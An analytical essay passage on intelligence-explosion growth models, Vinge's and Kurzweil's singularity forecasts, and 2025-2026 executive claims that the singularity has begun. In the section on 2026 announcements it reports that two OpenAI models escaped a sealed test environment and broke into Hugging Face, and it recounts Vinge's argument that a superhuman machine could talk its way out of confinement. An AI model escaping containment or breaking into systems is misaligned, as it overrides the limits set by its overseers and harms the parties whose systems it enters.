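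However, the burden depends on the size of the claim, and Thorstad disputes the claim that growth would stay fast over several orders of magnitude. Muehlhauser (2012) defends the more modest claim that there is a "good chance" vastly superhuman AI will follow human-level AI through an intelligence explosion, and declines to describe in detail how. If machines took forty years to become ten times as capable as people and then stopped improving, Thorstad's version of the hypothesis would be false, but people would still be far behind them, as Good predicted.

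Thorstad described the growth assumptions as "scientifically implausible" in the abstract of his earlier working paper and as "undersupported" in the published version. The second word fits his arguments better, because they show only that nobody has given good reasons to expect growth on this scale. They don't show that such growth won't happen.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

Bostrom offers a more detailed case than Chalmers, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His model has two quantities. Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, so it measures how strongly the system resists improvement. If I is intelligence, O optimization power and R recalcitrance, then

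dI/dt = O / R

Bostrom supposes that once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, O rises in proportion to I. The growth curve then depends on R. If R stays constant, dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If R falls as 1/I, as he assumes for an explosion towards infinity, dI/dt is proportional to I² and growth follows the hyperbola with p = 2. If R instead rises in proportion to I, dI/dt is constant and intelligence grows in a straight line.

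Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because engineers could quickly improve the first brain emulation, train a system on much more material (such as the Library of Congress), or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds this plausible but sees no reason why such improvements should continue long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single software insight might be enough, or that a system might reach a level of general reasoning at which it could rapidly improve itself. Thorstad thinks these suggestions only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

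Bostrom appeals to history to support the remaining assumption, that recalcitrance (R) falls as 1/I. If a system's capacity doubles every 18 months while the design effort stays roughly constant, the effort needed to add each unit of capacity must be falling as 1/I. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because doubling hardware capacity came to need eighteen times as much research. He also objects that hardware capacity is not the same as intelligence. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, even for hardware.

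This seems to be a mistake for hardware, because he measures effort per doubling, while Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. If effort rose eighteen-fold over the same period, the effort per additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If transistors were a fair measure of intelligence, R would have fallen roughly as 1/I^0.8. In Bostrom's model, that gives a p of about 1.8, so growth is still hyperbolic.

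Thorstad's other reply is much stronger. If each doubling of hardware adds a fixed number of points of intelligence, as it roughly does with chess ratings, then the effort per point rose eighteen-fold over the forty years of chip-making. If that trend continues, growth in Bostrom's model eventually slows down. Whether the chip-making data support an explosion or rule it out therefore depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

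Applying Bostrom's equation requires knowing how much more useful research a machine does when it becomes somewhat more capable, and how much research the next improvement then takes. Transistor counts and chess ratings don't measure either quantity. When Good, Chalmers and Bostrom wrote, nobody could measure them directly, because no machine was doing a substantial share of AI research.

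## Solomonoff's 1985 model of ever shorter doublings

Good's argument leaves open how long each machine would take to design the next. Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on the mathematics of machine learning since the 1950s, added a time scale. He supposed that AIs doing research would run on the computers they were improving, so better computers would mean more research.

In Ord's simplified version, the researchers need 2 years to double the speed of their computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that 6 months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … years. Each term covers half the remaining distance to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years.

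### Solomonoff's own equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, counted researchers instead of measuring their speed. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, and k is a constant:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = kc

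The first equation describes how spending adds researchers, and adds them faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff thought the cost of computing was halving about every four years, which gives k = ln 2 / 4 = 0.173. Together the equations give

dc/dt = k(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth follows the hyperbola with p = 2, as in the population curve of 1960.

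If R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff calculated that c then becomes infinite after 4.62 years, compared with 11.11 years if R = 0.1 and 21.51 years if R = 0.01. An exact solution shortens each time by about 0.1 years. Cutting spending to a hundredth therefore makes the time until c becomes infinite less than five times as long.

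Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost 10 million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his equivalent of the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. He expected the price of all ten thousand to fall a thousandfold in forty years, to 100 million dollars in 2025. If spending is then 10 million dollars a year, R is 0.1 and the "infinity point" comes about 11 years later, in 2036.

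This date assumes that the software is ready. Solomonoff thought the most critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. The forecast is hard to test because this range is so wide.

Solomonoff did not expect an actual infinity, but he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years. In his equation with R = 0.1, the community takes about 5.3 years to double and 9.8 to reach ten times its starting size. It grows from ten to a hundred times that size within the last fourteen months before the equation reaches infinity. Solomonoff warned that when equations in science produce an infinity, they usually stop holding as it approaches, so most of his hundredfold growth comes where the model is least reliable.

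The weakest assumption is that twice as many researchers make computing improve twice as fast. Solomonoff's second equation implies that the eighteen-fold rise in chip research between 1971 and 2014 should have cut the doubling time from two years to about six weeks, but the doubling time hardly changed. He recognised that past progress had depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and wrote that for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He also thought he might have underestimated the machines, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than separate scientists can.

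### How much feedback is enough

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) investigated how far he could weaken the feedback before the blow-up disappeared. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power. For example, a better sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and a denser circuit each multiply the effect of the others. He then rejected this assumption as too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete.

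In a weaker version, computing power V is the square of knowledge W. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computing power grows only as the square of time, which is slower than any exponential. If computers also add knowledge in proportion to their power, the equation becomes dW/dt = 1 + W², and W still reaches infinity in finite time. But if V is proportional to W, growth is exponential and W remains finite at every date.

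Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to produce the second, and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The generations then last 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and the infinite series of them takes 3.3 years in total. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, they last 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. A million of these generations would take about 29 years, but the total grows without limit as generations are added, so there is no blow-up date.

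Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the exact threshold for a blow-up. Any growth exponent above 1 produces one, so he tried dA/dt = A(1 + log A), where log is the natural logarithm. Growth is then slightly more than proportional to A, but the logarithm rises more slowly than any power of A. The result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity. Squaring the factor (1 + log A) makes A reach infinity in finite time again.

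The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred growth of this kind. He derived it in two ways in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. In the first, knowledge grows in proportion to the power of computers multiplied by the resources people devote to them. If those resources grow exponentially, so does the growth rate of knowledge. The second treats knowledge as a network. Each of n users gains a benefit proportional to log n, so the network's total value is proportional to n log n. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n², which Kurzweil thought an overstatement. Growth at a rate proportional to n² reaches infinity at a definite date, unlike growth at a rate proportional to n log n.

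Kurzweil chose a double exponential because he thought it fitted past trends and because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. But finite resources are almost as much of a problem for a double exponential. If A starts at 2.7 and follows dA/dt = kA log A, it passes 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, before its growth rate has doubled eight times. Resource limits would stop either curve, so they give little reason to prefer one over the other.

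### Faster than exponential without a blow-up

Ord explains in general what separates these cases. In models of the form dA/dt = kA^p, all superexponential growth reaches infinity in a finite time. He points out that this follows from the choice of a power law, and that other superexponential growth need not do so.

Whether capability becomes infinite in a finite time depends on how quickly the doubling times shrink. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the total time is finite. With dA/dt = A log A and a starting level of 2, the first four doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time, and later ones shrink roughly as 1/n. The sum of these times has no limit, so capability stays finite at any finite time, even though its growth rate keeps rising.

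Such an equation could describe AI research if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. But Ord considers this a narrow range. If researchers duplicate one another's work, or ideas get harder to find, growth could easily fall outside it. He would have treated it as an interesting footnote if improvement were continuous.

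Real improvement comes in rounds. Engineers design a chip, build it and only then use it to design another. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to matter much, but a round of AI development can last months or years.

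Suppose capability starts at 2 and each round adds the square of its current level. Capability then goes 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and after ten rounds it has 417 digits. If each round takes a year, capability is still finite on every date. The corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after six months. The growth rule is the same, but in the continuous version each gain immediately adds to further growth.

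### Two conditions for a blow-up

Under Ord's theorem, improvement in rounds has a blow-up date if and only if capability eventually exceeds every level and the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no ceiling. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and since each round adds a finite amount, capability on that date is finite. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds cannot raise it above that ceiling.

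If both hold and all the rounds together take four years, capability goes to infinity by the end of the fourth year. Because capability grows without bound, it passes any given level after a finite number of rounds, and those rounds all finish within the four years.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as Ord shows with two examples. Suppose that capability starts at 1 in both. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability.

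In the first process, capability never becomes infinite in a finite time. The rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on. The third and fourth together take more than half a year, as do the next four, the next eight, and each later group twice as long as the one before, so the total time grows without limit. Yet after four rounds, or 25 months, capability is already a number with 620 digits.

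The second process does blow up, after about 100.6 years. Its gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up without limit for the same reason, while the slightly larger power makes the times add up to a finite total. But capability is still only about 226 after 90 years and about 1,050 a day before the blow-up.

Whether a model contains a blow-up is therefore a poor guide to how much change people would notice. The second process would also need rounds shorter than a second by its seventeenth year, and no method of building and testing machines could keep speeding up like that.

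### How short a round can get

The improvement loops that Ord considers range in length from decades to seconds. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips, could take decades. Developing a better pretraining run, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. In seconds, an AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

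The scaffold loop, in which a fixed model keeps rewriting the software around it, improves only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research. This makes it a weaker candidate for a blow-up than it might seem. It may find some gains, but Ord thinks they would quickly run out unless the model itself changed. The fast loop needs results from slower ones to continue.

AI could shorten the slow loops too. If each new system makes training faster, its successor can arrive sooner. Still, Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, because each loop probably has some minimum time for an improvement. This seems right for chip factories, which have to process physical materials. The minimum for software is less obvious, and its length matters much more to a forecast than whether it is exactly zero.

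If each generation takes some minimum time, the pattern of growth eventually depends on the gain per generation. Growth is linear if each generation adds a fixed amount and exponential if each adds a fixed percentage. Suppose that in the example of 2, 1 and 0.5 years no doubling can take less than three months. After four years, when the original model reaches infinity, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. They are 512 times as fast after five years and 8,192 times as fast after six.

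### Ord's phases and ceilings

Ord finds one path of this kind plausible. At first people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. AI systems then take over more of the work and shorten the generation time, so the growth rate rises. This superexponential period ends when generations cannot get any shorter. Automated research then produces exponential growth again, at a much higher rate than at first. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling.

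On a logarithmic chart, the move from the first exponential to the second is a lasting change in slope. The change need not include a jump above the trend, because a shorter round can deliver the same gain as before. A hyperbola could fit the middle of this path well and still imply a blow-up that never happens.

Ord names six ceilings that could produce the plateau:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.
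- Physical resources limit how much intelligence anyone can build. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion to others would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may use its hardware much less well than some other kind of algorithm could.
- Training data leave out a lot, including context and knowledge that people cannot put into words.
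- The first system in the series may have limitations that stop the process before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

If any of these but the first stops an intelligence explosion, the resulting machine could be far from perfect, and two explosions with different starting systems could end at different levels. Writers sometimes assume that only the first could stop an explosion, and so treat the resulting machine as omniscient or perfectly rational.

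In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin, 2026), Ord said recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule one out.

### Abrupt change without infinity

A transition can be abrupt for the people living through it even without this acceleration towards infinity. Ord gives the example of research that runs ten times as fast as it would with people alone. If A(t) is the path that human researchers would have followed, the new path is A(10t). The curve has the same shape, but a decade of progress arrives every year. Laws, safety research and companies' own deliberations would have a tenth of the usual time to keep up.

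Rising growth rates do not show that a blow-up is coming, either. If a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent in the first month and the monthly rate then rises by 10 points each month, the measure grows about 310-fold in a year but remains finite on every later date. Ord notes that the continuous version of this pattern, e^(0.05t²) with t in months, has no vertical asymptote.

No finite amount of data can establish whether either of Ord's conditions holds, because both concern the whole future of the process. Returns could be high now and fall later, or be low for years and then rise. Ord would still count strong returns to better AI as some evidence for an explosion, and weak returns as evidence against one. But near the borderline, a tiny difference in returns determines whether an explosion happens, and measurements of intelligence are much too rough to detect it.

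He therefore recommends tracking the generation time, and suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows. The doubling time would be a poor substitute because it can shrink towards zero if each generation brings larger gains, even when generations take as long as before.

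## Vinge's 1993 forecast and the claim that it has come true

Solomonoff's equations describe how research would speed up once machines joined in, while Vernor Vinge's forecast is mainly about when this would start. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) said he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, he added dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

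Counted from the symposium, the thirty years ran out in March 2023. Nobody had built a superhuman intelligence by then, so that version of the forecast failed. The wider window is still open in December 2026, with four years left. In his abstract, Vinge predicted only "the technological means" within thirty years. This is much harder to check, because people could have powerful enough computers without knowing what to run on them.

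Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might reach it by themselves, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. He thought the third route, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably much easier than AI because engineers would start with a mind that already worked.

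His date rested largely on the trend in computer hardware. At a 1992 workshop that he cites, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's window. But one minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap would close in about 20 years and the second in about 66, so parity could come in 2012 or in 2058.

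Vinge also expected the software to be tricky and to arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain, but he didn't estimate how long after. Given how much the experts disagreed about hardware alone, his window seems too narrow.

### Signs he expected beforehand

Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. Science fiction writers already found it hard to imagine a plausible far future, and he thought other creative people would have the same difficulty. He also expected the idea of the singularity to become familiar. It has, but this is weak evidence for his forecast, since the word could also spread because it is good publicity.

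Vinge also wrote that if no singularity was coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines. But the chip data that Thorstad cites show Moore's law continuing until 2014.

In his 1998 reply to critics, Vinge named a more specific sign. He would bet on failure if programmers went on engineering large systems step by step, but he thought the singularity was probably on its way if they turned to biological methods and, within ten or fifteen years, the most powerful systems were best described in animal terms. This was a good guess, because developers train today's large neural networks instead of writing out their rules.

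The same reply lists lasting technological unemployment, as opposed to jobs moving between sectors, but the evidence here is less favourable. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cites a Wall Street Journal report that large employers who had held back on hiring now want to add staff, partly because of AI's costs and limitations.

### Two versions of the barrier

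Vinge called the event a singularity because it would be "a point where our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky calls this claim the event horizon. Forecasts of technology assume that people will develop it, and that assumption would no longer be true after the singularity.

In the weak version, forecasts based on human actors become less accurate, perhaps much less. In his 1998 reply, Vinge said he still found this "mild form" very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong version, in which nothing can be known. But he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it and that a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible.

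The strong version requires minds better than ours, not just faster. Vinge illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. A human mind running at a million times normal speed would be formidable, but people could eventually follow its reasoning.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. Hanson himself complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. He asked Vinge to rebuke fans who scolded others for trying. Vinge answered that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

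In the two-week email discussion that followed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney examined the popular comparison between people facing superhuman minds and insects facing people. Insects understand nothing about human society, but butterflies successfully avoid people, and lice and cockroaches have thrived among them. Insects' crude models work for the few things that matter to them. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some of what superhuman minds do without understanding their thoughts.

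This seems enough to reject the strong version. Hanson accepted the weak one but pointed out that it is not very controversial without a date, since most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants a billion years from now might be hard to imagine. Vinge's radical claim was that superhuman AI would arrive within decades and make the world that hard to imagine within a few years.

Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected another leap from machines that run such simulations faster still. Hanson objected that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains stayed at the same speed, and that computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress.

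Finney replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's total thinking power to show an effect. Hanson answered that even if computers came to dominate that total, the economy would double perhaps every two years on present trends. That would be growth of 41 per cent a year, which is extraordinary but much slower than the doubling every month or two that Vinge had in mind.

### A forecast of the end of forecasting

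There is a tension in predicting that prediction will fail. The usual reply is that we can predict when we will reach a barrier without knowing what lies beyond it, just as a driver can say when the car will reach a fog bank two miles ahead without knowing what is inside. Vinge's range of dates is this kind of forecast, because people will still be making the computers until the event, so the old models should work until then.

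The reply covers only half of what Vinge predicted. He also made claims about the period that is supposed to be unpredictable, including that the human era would end "shortly after" superhuman intelligence arrived and that nobody could safely confine a superhuman machine. To argue the second claim, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and expected that the readers would eventually talk their way out. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on predicting what a superhuman mind would do. Vinge also predicted that such minds would communicate at very high bandwidth and might copy and merge parts of themselves.

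Vinge can keep these predictions if he gives up the strong version. His warning about confinement then becomes an ordinary, uncertain forecast that others can dispute. By September 1998 he was treating the whole subject more like this. He ranked a very abrupt takeoff as the most likely outcome. His second most likely was that no singularity would happen because people never learned to manage complex software.

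### The announcements of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) interpreted the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's own claim was more cautious. He wrote that AI tools were helping researchers build better AI, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

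Altman mostly used "singularity" to mean accelerating change. He expected it to happen "bit by bit", and thought that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He described exponential progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. But an exponential curve has no special point, so its shape is no evidence that anyone crossed a horizon in 2025.

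Altman then forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out novel insights. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading models were beginning to produce original discoveries. If so, he correctly predicted a development a year past the supposed event horizon, which is some evidence that he had not crossed one in Vinge's sense.

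Critics such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found Altman's essay too comforting. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz wrote that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said on a podcast in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he described as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" (LaPresse, 2026). The same month he posted on X that 2026 was the year of the singularity, according to Fair Observer. A few weeks later, he described a social network for AI agents as "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026).

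Passing a point of no return doesn't make the future unpredictable. A pilot halfway across an ocean may have too little fuel to turn back but still know exactly where the plane will land. Musk, too, was confident about what lay ahead, which he said was an age of extraordinary abundance. Electrek (2026) notes that in 2024 he had predicted artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026. This record is a reason to give his announcement little weight, though it doesn't show that he was wrong this time.

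Altman went further on the *Relentless* podcast on 25 July 2026, saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman does not define the singularity in his published remarks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, interprets them in light of the 2025 essay and takes him to mean a transformation that begins while people remain in control and daily life seems normal. On that interpretation, each new capability can count as a further sign that the singularity has begun, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim.

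### The experts who answered no

Brian Jackson, a research director at the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve more than an AI escaping a test environment. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. OpenAI's models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter made two objections in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). The first is that today's models can't make themselves smarter, because their internal parameters are fixed after training. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. This objection is true but irrelevant, because Good and Vinge were thinking of machines that build better successors, which a machine could do without changing itself. Their second objection, that people still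 start every round of training and engineering, is better.

Their other objection is that human and machine intelligence are too different to rank on a single scale. Machines far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that any child can do. If that is right, it counts against Vinge as much as Altman, because no future machine could clearly pass the human level either.

Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, so he tried several definitions. He found them unmet because people can still switch the systems off, have not merged with machines, and can still see some way into the future. For Good's ultraintelligent machine, he used ten tasks from an earlier bet, which a system as good as the best humans should manage. By his count, made in the summer, current AI could do no more than two. Newer models may do more, but a machine would have to go well beyond these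 ten tasks to meet Good's definition.

### Vinge's own criterion

Vinge called superhuman intelligence "the essence of the Singularity" and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. In a 2025 essay, Altman described humanity as only "close to" digital superintelligence. Musk wrote in the summer of 2026 that AI was "already superhuman at many things", but this would not have satisfied Vinge even in 1993. Vinge thought then that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he still placed the singularity in the future.

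Vinge also expected greater-than-human intelligence to drive progress. In August 2026, Axios reported that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers, and that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement.

Vinge warned that the start might surprise even the researchers involved, so people could conceivably miss it. But he expected the post-human era to follow within a month or two, or even a day or two. More than four months after Altman's podcast and eleven after Musk's, people still run governments and AI companies. A slow takeoff, which Vinge considered less likely, would allow more time.

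The announcements don't seem to fit his third route either, because that would require people with AI assistants to already count as superhuman. Altman mentions scientists who say they are two or three times as productive as before. That is a large gain, but other scientists can still understand a laboratory that does three years' work in one.

A looser criterion would put the singularity much earlier. In the 1998 discussion, Damien Sullivan argued that companies already make things, such as the Boeing 747, that no single person can fully understand. In that sense, he said, the singularity had already happened or was in progress. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had said one version of it happened centuries ago.

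## Kurzweil's forecasts from the price of computing

Ray Kurzweil based his dates on a chart of the price of computing, whereas Vinge relied on experts who disagreed widely about hardware. Since 1999, Kurzweil has forecast human-level AI by 2029, and since 2005, he has forecast a singularity in 2045. He published enough of his figures for other people to check them.

Kurzweil's test for human-level AI is the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. On the radio programme Science Friday, he also described human-level AI as the point where "a computer can do anything a human can do". He uses "the singularity" to mean a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and become vastly more intelligent. Unlike Vinge, he thinks people can already say meaningful things about life after the singularity.

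### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many calculations per second each provided for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law covers. Performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

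Kurzweil explains the falling price of computing with his law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so the work gets faster, and cheaper computing attracts more money, which speeds up the work further. Each technology follows an S-curve that levels off near its limits, but by then engineers have found a replacement. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

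This is a plausible account of why computing got cheaper, but four changes of technology are a small sample from which to conclude that a replacement will always arrive on time. Kurzweil also applied the law to technology in general and to biological evolution, using a chart of historical events as part of his evidence. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* says he seems to have picked examples that fit and left out the many technologies that don't. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) notes, for example, that passenger aircraft are about as fast as they were 70 years ago, and that American productivity grew by 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019.

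Kurzweil's description of the computing data has changed. In 2001 he stressed that his points curved upwards on a logarithmic chart, where ordinary exponential growth would form a straight line. In a 2024 interview, Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, he called the updated chart "an absolute straight line". It runs from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 130 billion in 2023, a doubling every 18 or 19 months. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he gives the current doubling time as about 16 months. That is a little faster than the long-run average but slower than the one year he reported in 2001, so his account of the data no longer includes most of the acceleration that gave the law its name.

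### From one brain to two dates

To connect the chart to intelligence, Kurzweil estimated how many calculations a brain performs. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ per second. He then extended the curve with a formula that he fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

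S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. It reaches about 10¹⁶, roughly one brain, in 2023.

Kurzweil accepted that this hardware would be useless without the right software. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument that the software would be ready in time. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year, and that working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. He concluded that machines would have both the hardware and the software to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts points out that he never expressed the progress of software in years, so he had no calculation that led from 2023, his date for the hardware, to 2029.

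The argument for 2045 has more steps:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, which buys a billion times as much, or 10²⁶.
3. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also come to 10²⁶, so each year's new computers will match the whole human race.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶, and each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

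Kurzweil says the third step is not yet a singularity but the fourth is. AI Impacts sees no reason to draw the line there. If machines equal to the whole human race appear every year in the 2030s, that could already be profoundly disruptive, and nothing special happens when the ratio reaches a billion.

The dates don't quite match his formula either. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the same book, projects that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second around 2049. For 2045 the formula gives 2.4 × 10²⁴, so the new computers would have 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, about a fortieth of what he claimed.

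| | 2001 essay | 2005 book | 2024 sequel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second in a brain | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶, or 10¹⁹ for a detailed simulation | 10¹⁴ |
| Doubling time of computing per dollar | 1 year and falling | 1 year and falling | about 16 months |
| $1,000 buys one brain | about 2023 | about 2023 | already reached, on these figures |
| $1,000 buys all human brains | about 2049 | mid-2040s in the text, 2049 in the appendix | no date |

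Kurzweil has also lowered his forecast of how much the singularity will increase human intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, quotes his earlier claim that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045. In his sequel, he writes of "many millions-fold".

### What $1,000 buys in 2026

According to Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 bought 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2023. His formula had predicted about 80 times as many. *Halfway to the Singularity* also puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude.

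For 2026, the formula predicts that $1,000 will buy 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If performance per dollar has kept doubling every 16 months since 2023, $1,000 now buys about 6 × 10¹⁴, or about 1/180 of the prediction. The figure for Nvidia's B200, an AI data-centre chip, is even lower. The B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and when Nvidia announced it in 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a price of $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, $1,000 buys 6.4 × 10¹³ operations per second, about 1/1,700 of the prediction, and this excludes the cost of the rest of the computer.

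The result depends on what counts as a calculation. The B200 does about four times as many operations on 4-bit numbers, so counting those would reduce the shortfall to about 400-fold. Older machines are harder to compare. In *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a software engineer reviewing the sequel recalls that manufacturers used to rate mainframes in instructions per second, although one instruction might take a single clock cycle and another six. He also notes that Google only rents out the chips behind the chart's last two points, so Kurzweil had to convert their prices.

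From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil's projection assumed operations specialised for neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. AI chips now perform such operations, but the price is still far above his curve, so he can't explain the shortfall by saying that he meant a simpler kind of calculation.

For the brain, a calculation is roughly one signal passing through one connection, and nobody knows how many chip operations that equals. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁹ for a detailed simulation assumes a thousand operations per signal. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead measures communication by counting how often a system passes a message along a link in a network. The brain does this between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ times per second, which was less than ten times the rate of the supercomputers of the time.

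The table's lower estimate of 10¹⁴ comes from *Will our children become cyborgs?*, while *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that Kurzweil has kept to 10¹⁶. If the lower figure is right, $1,000 did buy a brain's worth of computing in 2023, as forecast. But the hardware fell short of the forecast by a factor of 80, and the date was met only because the target was lowered a hundredfold. He may have had good biological reasons for the change, but his estimates now range over five orders of magnitude, and a forecaster could get almost any date by choosing among them.

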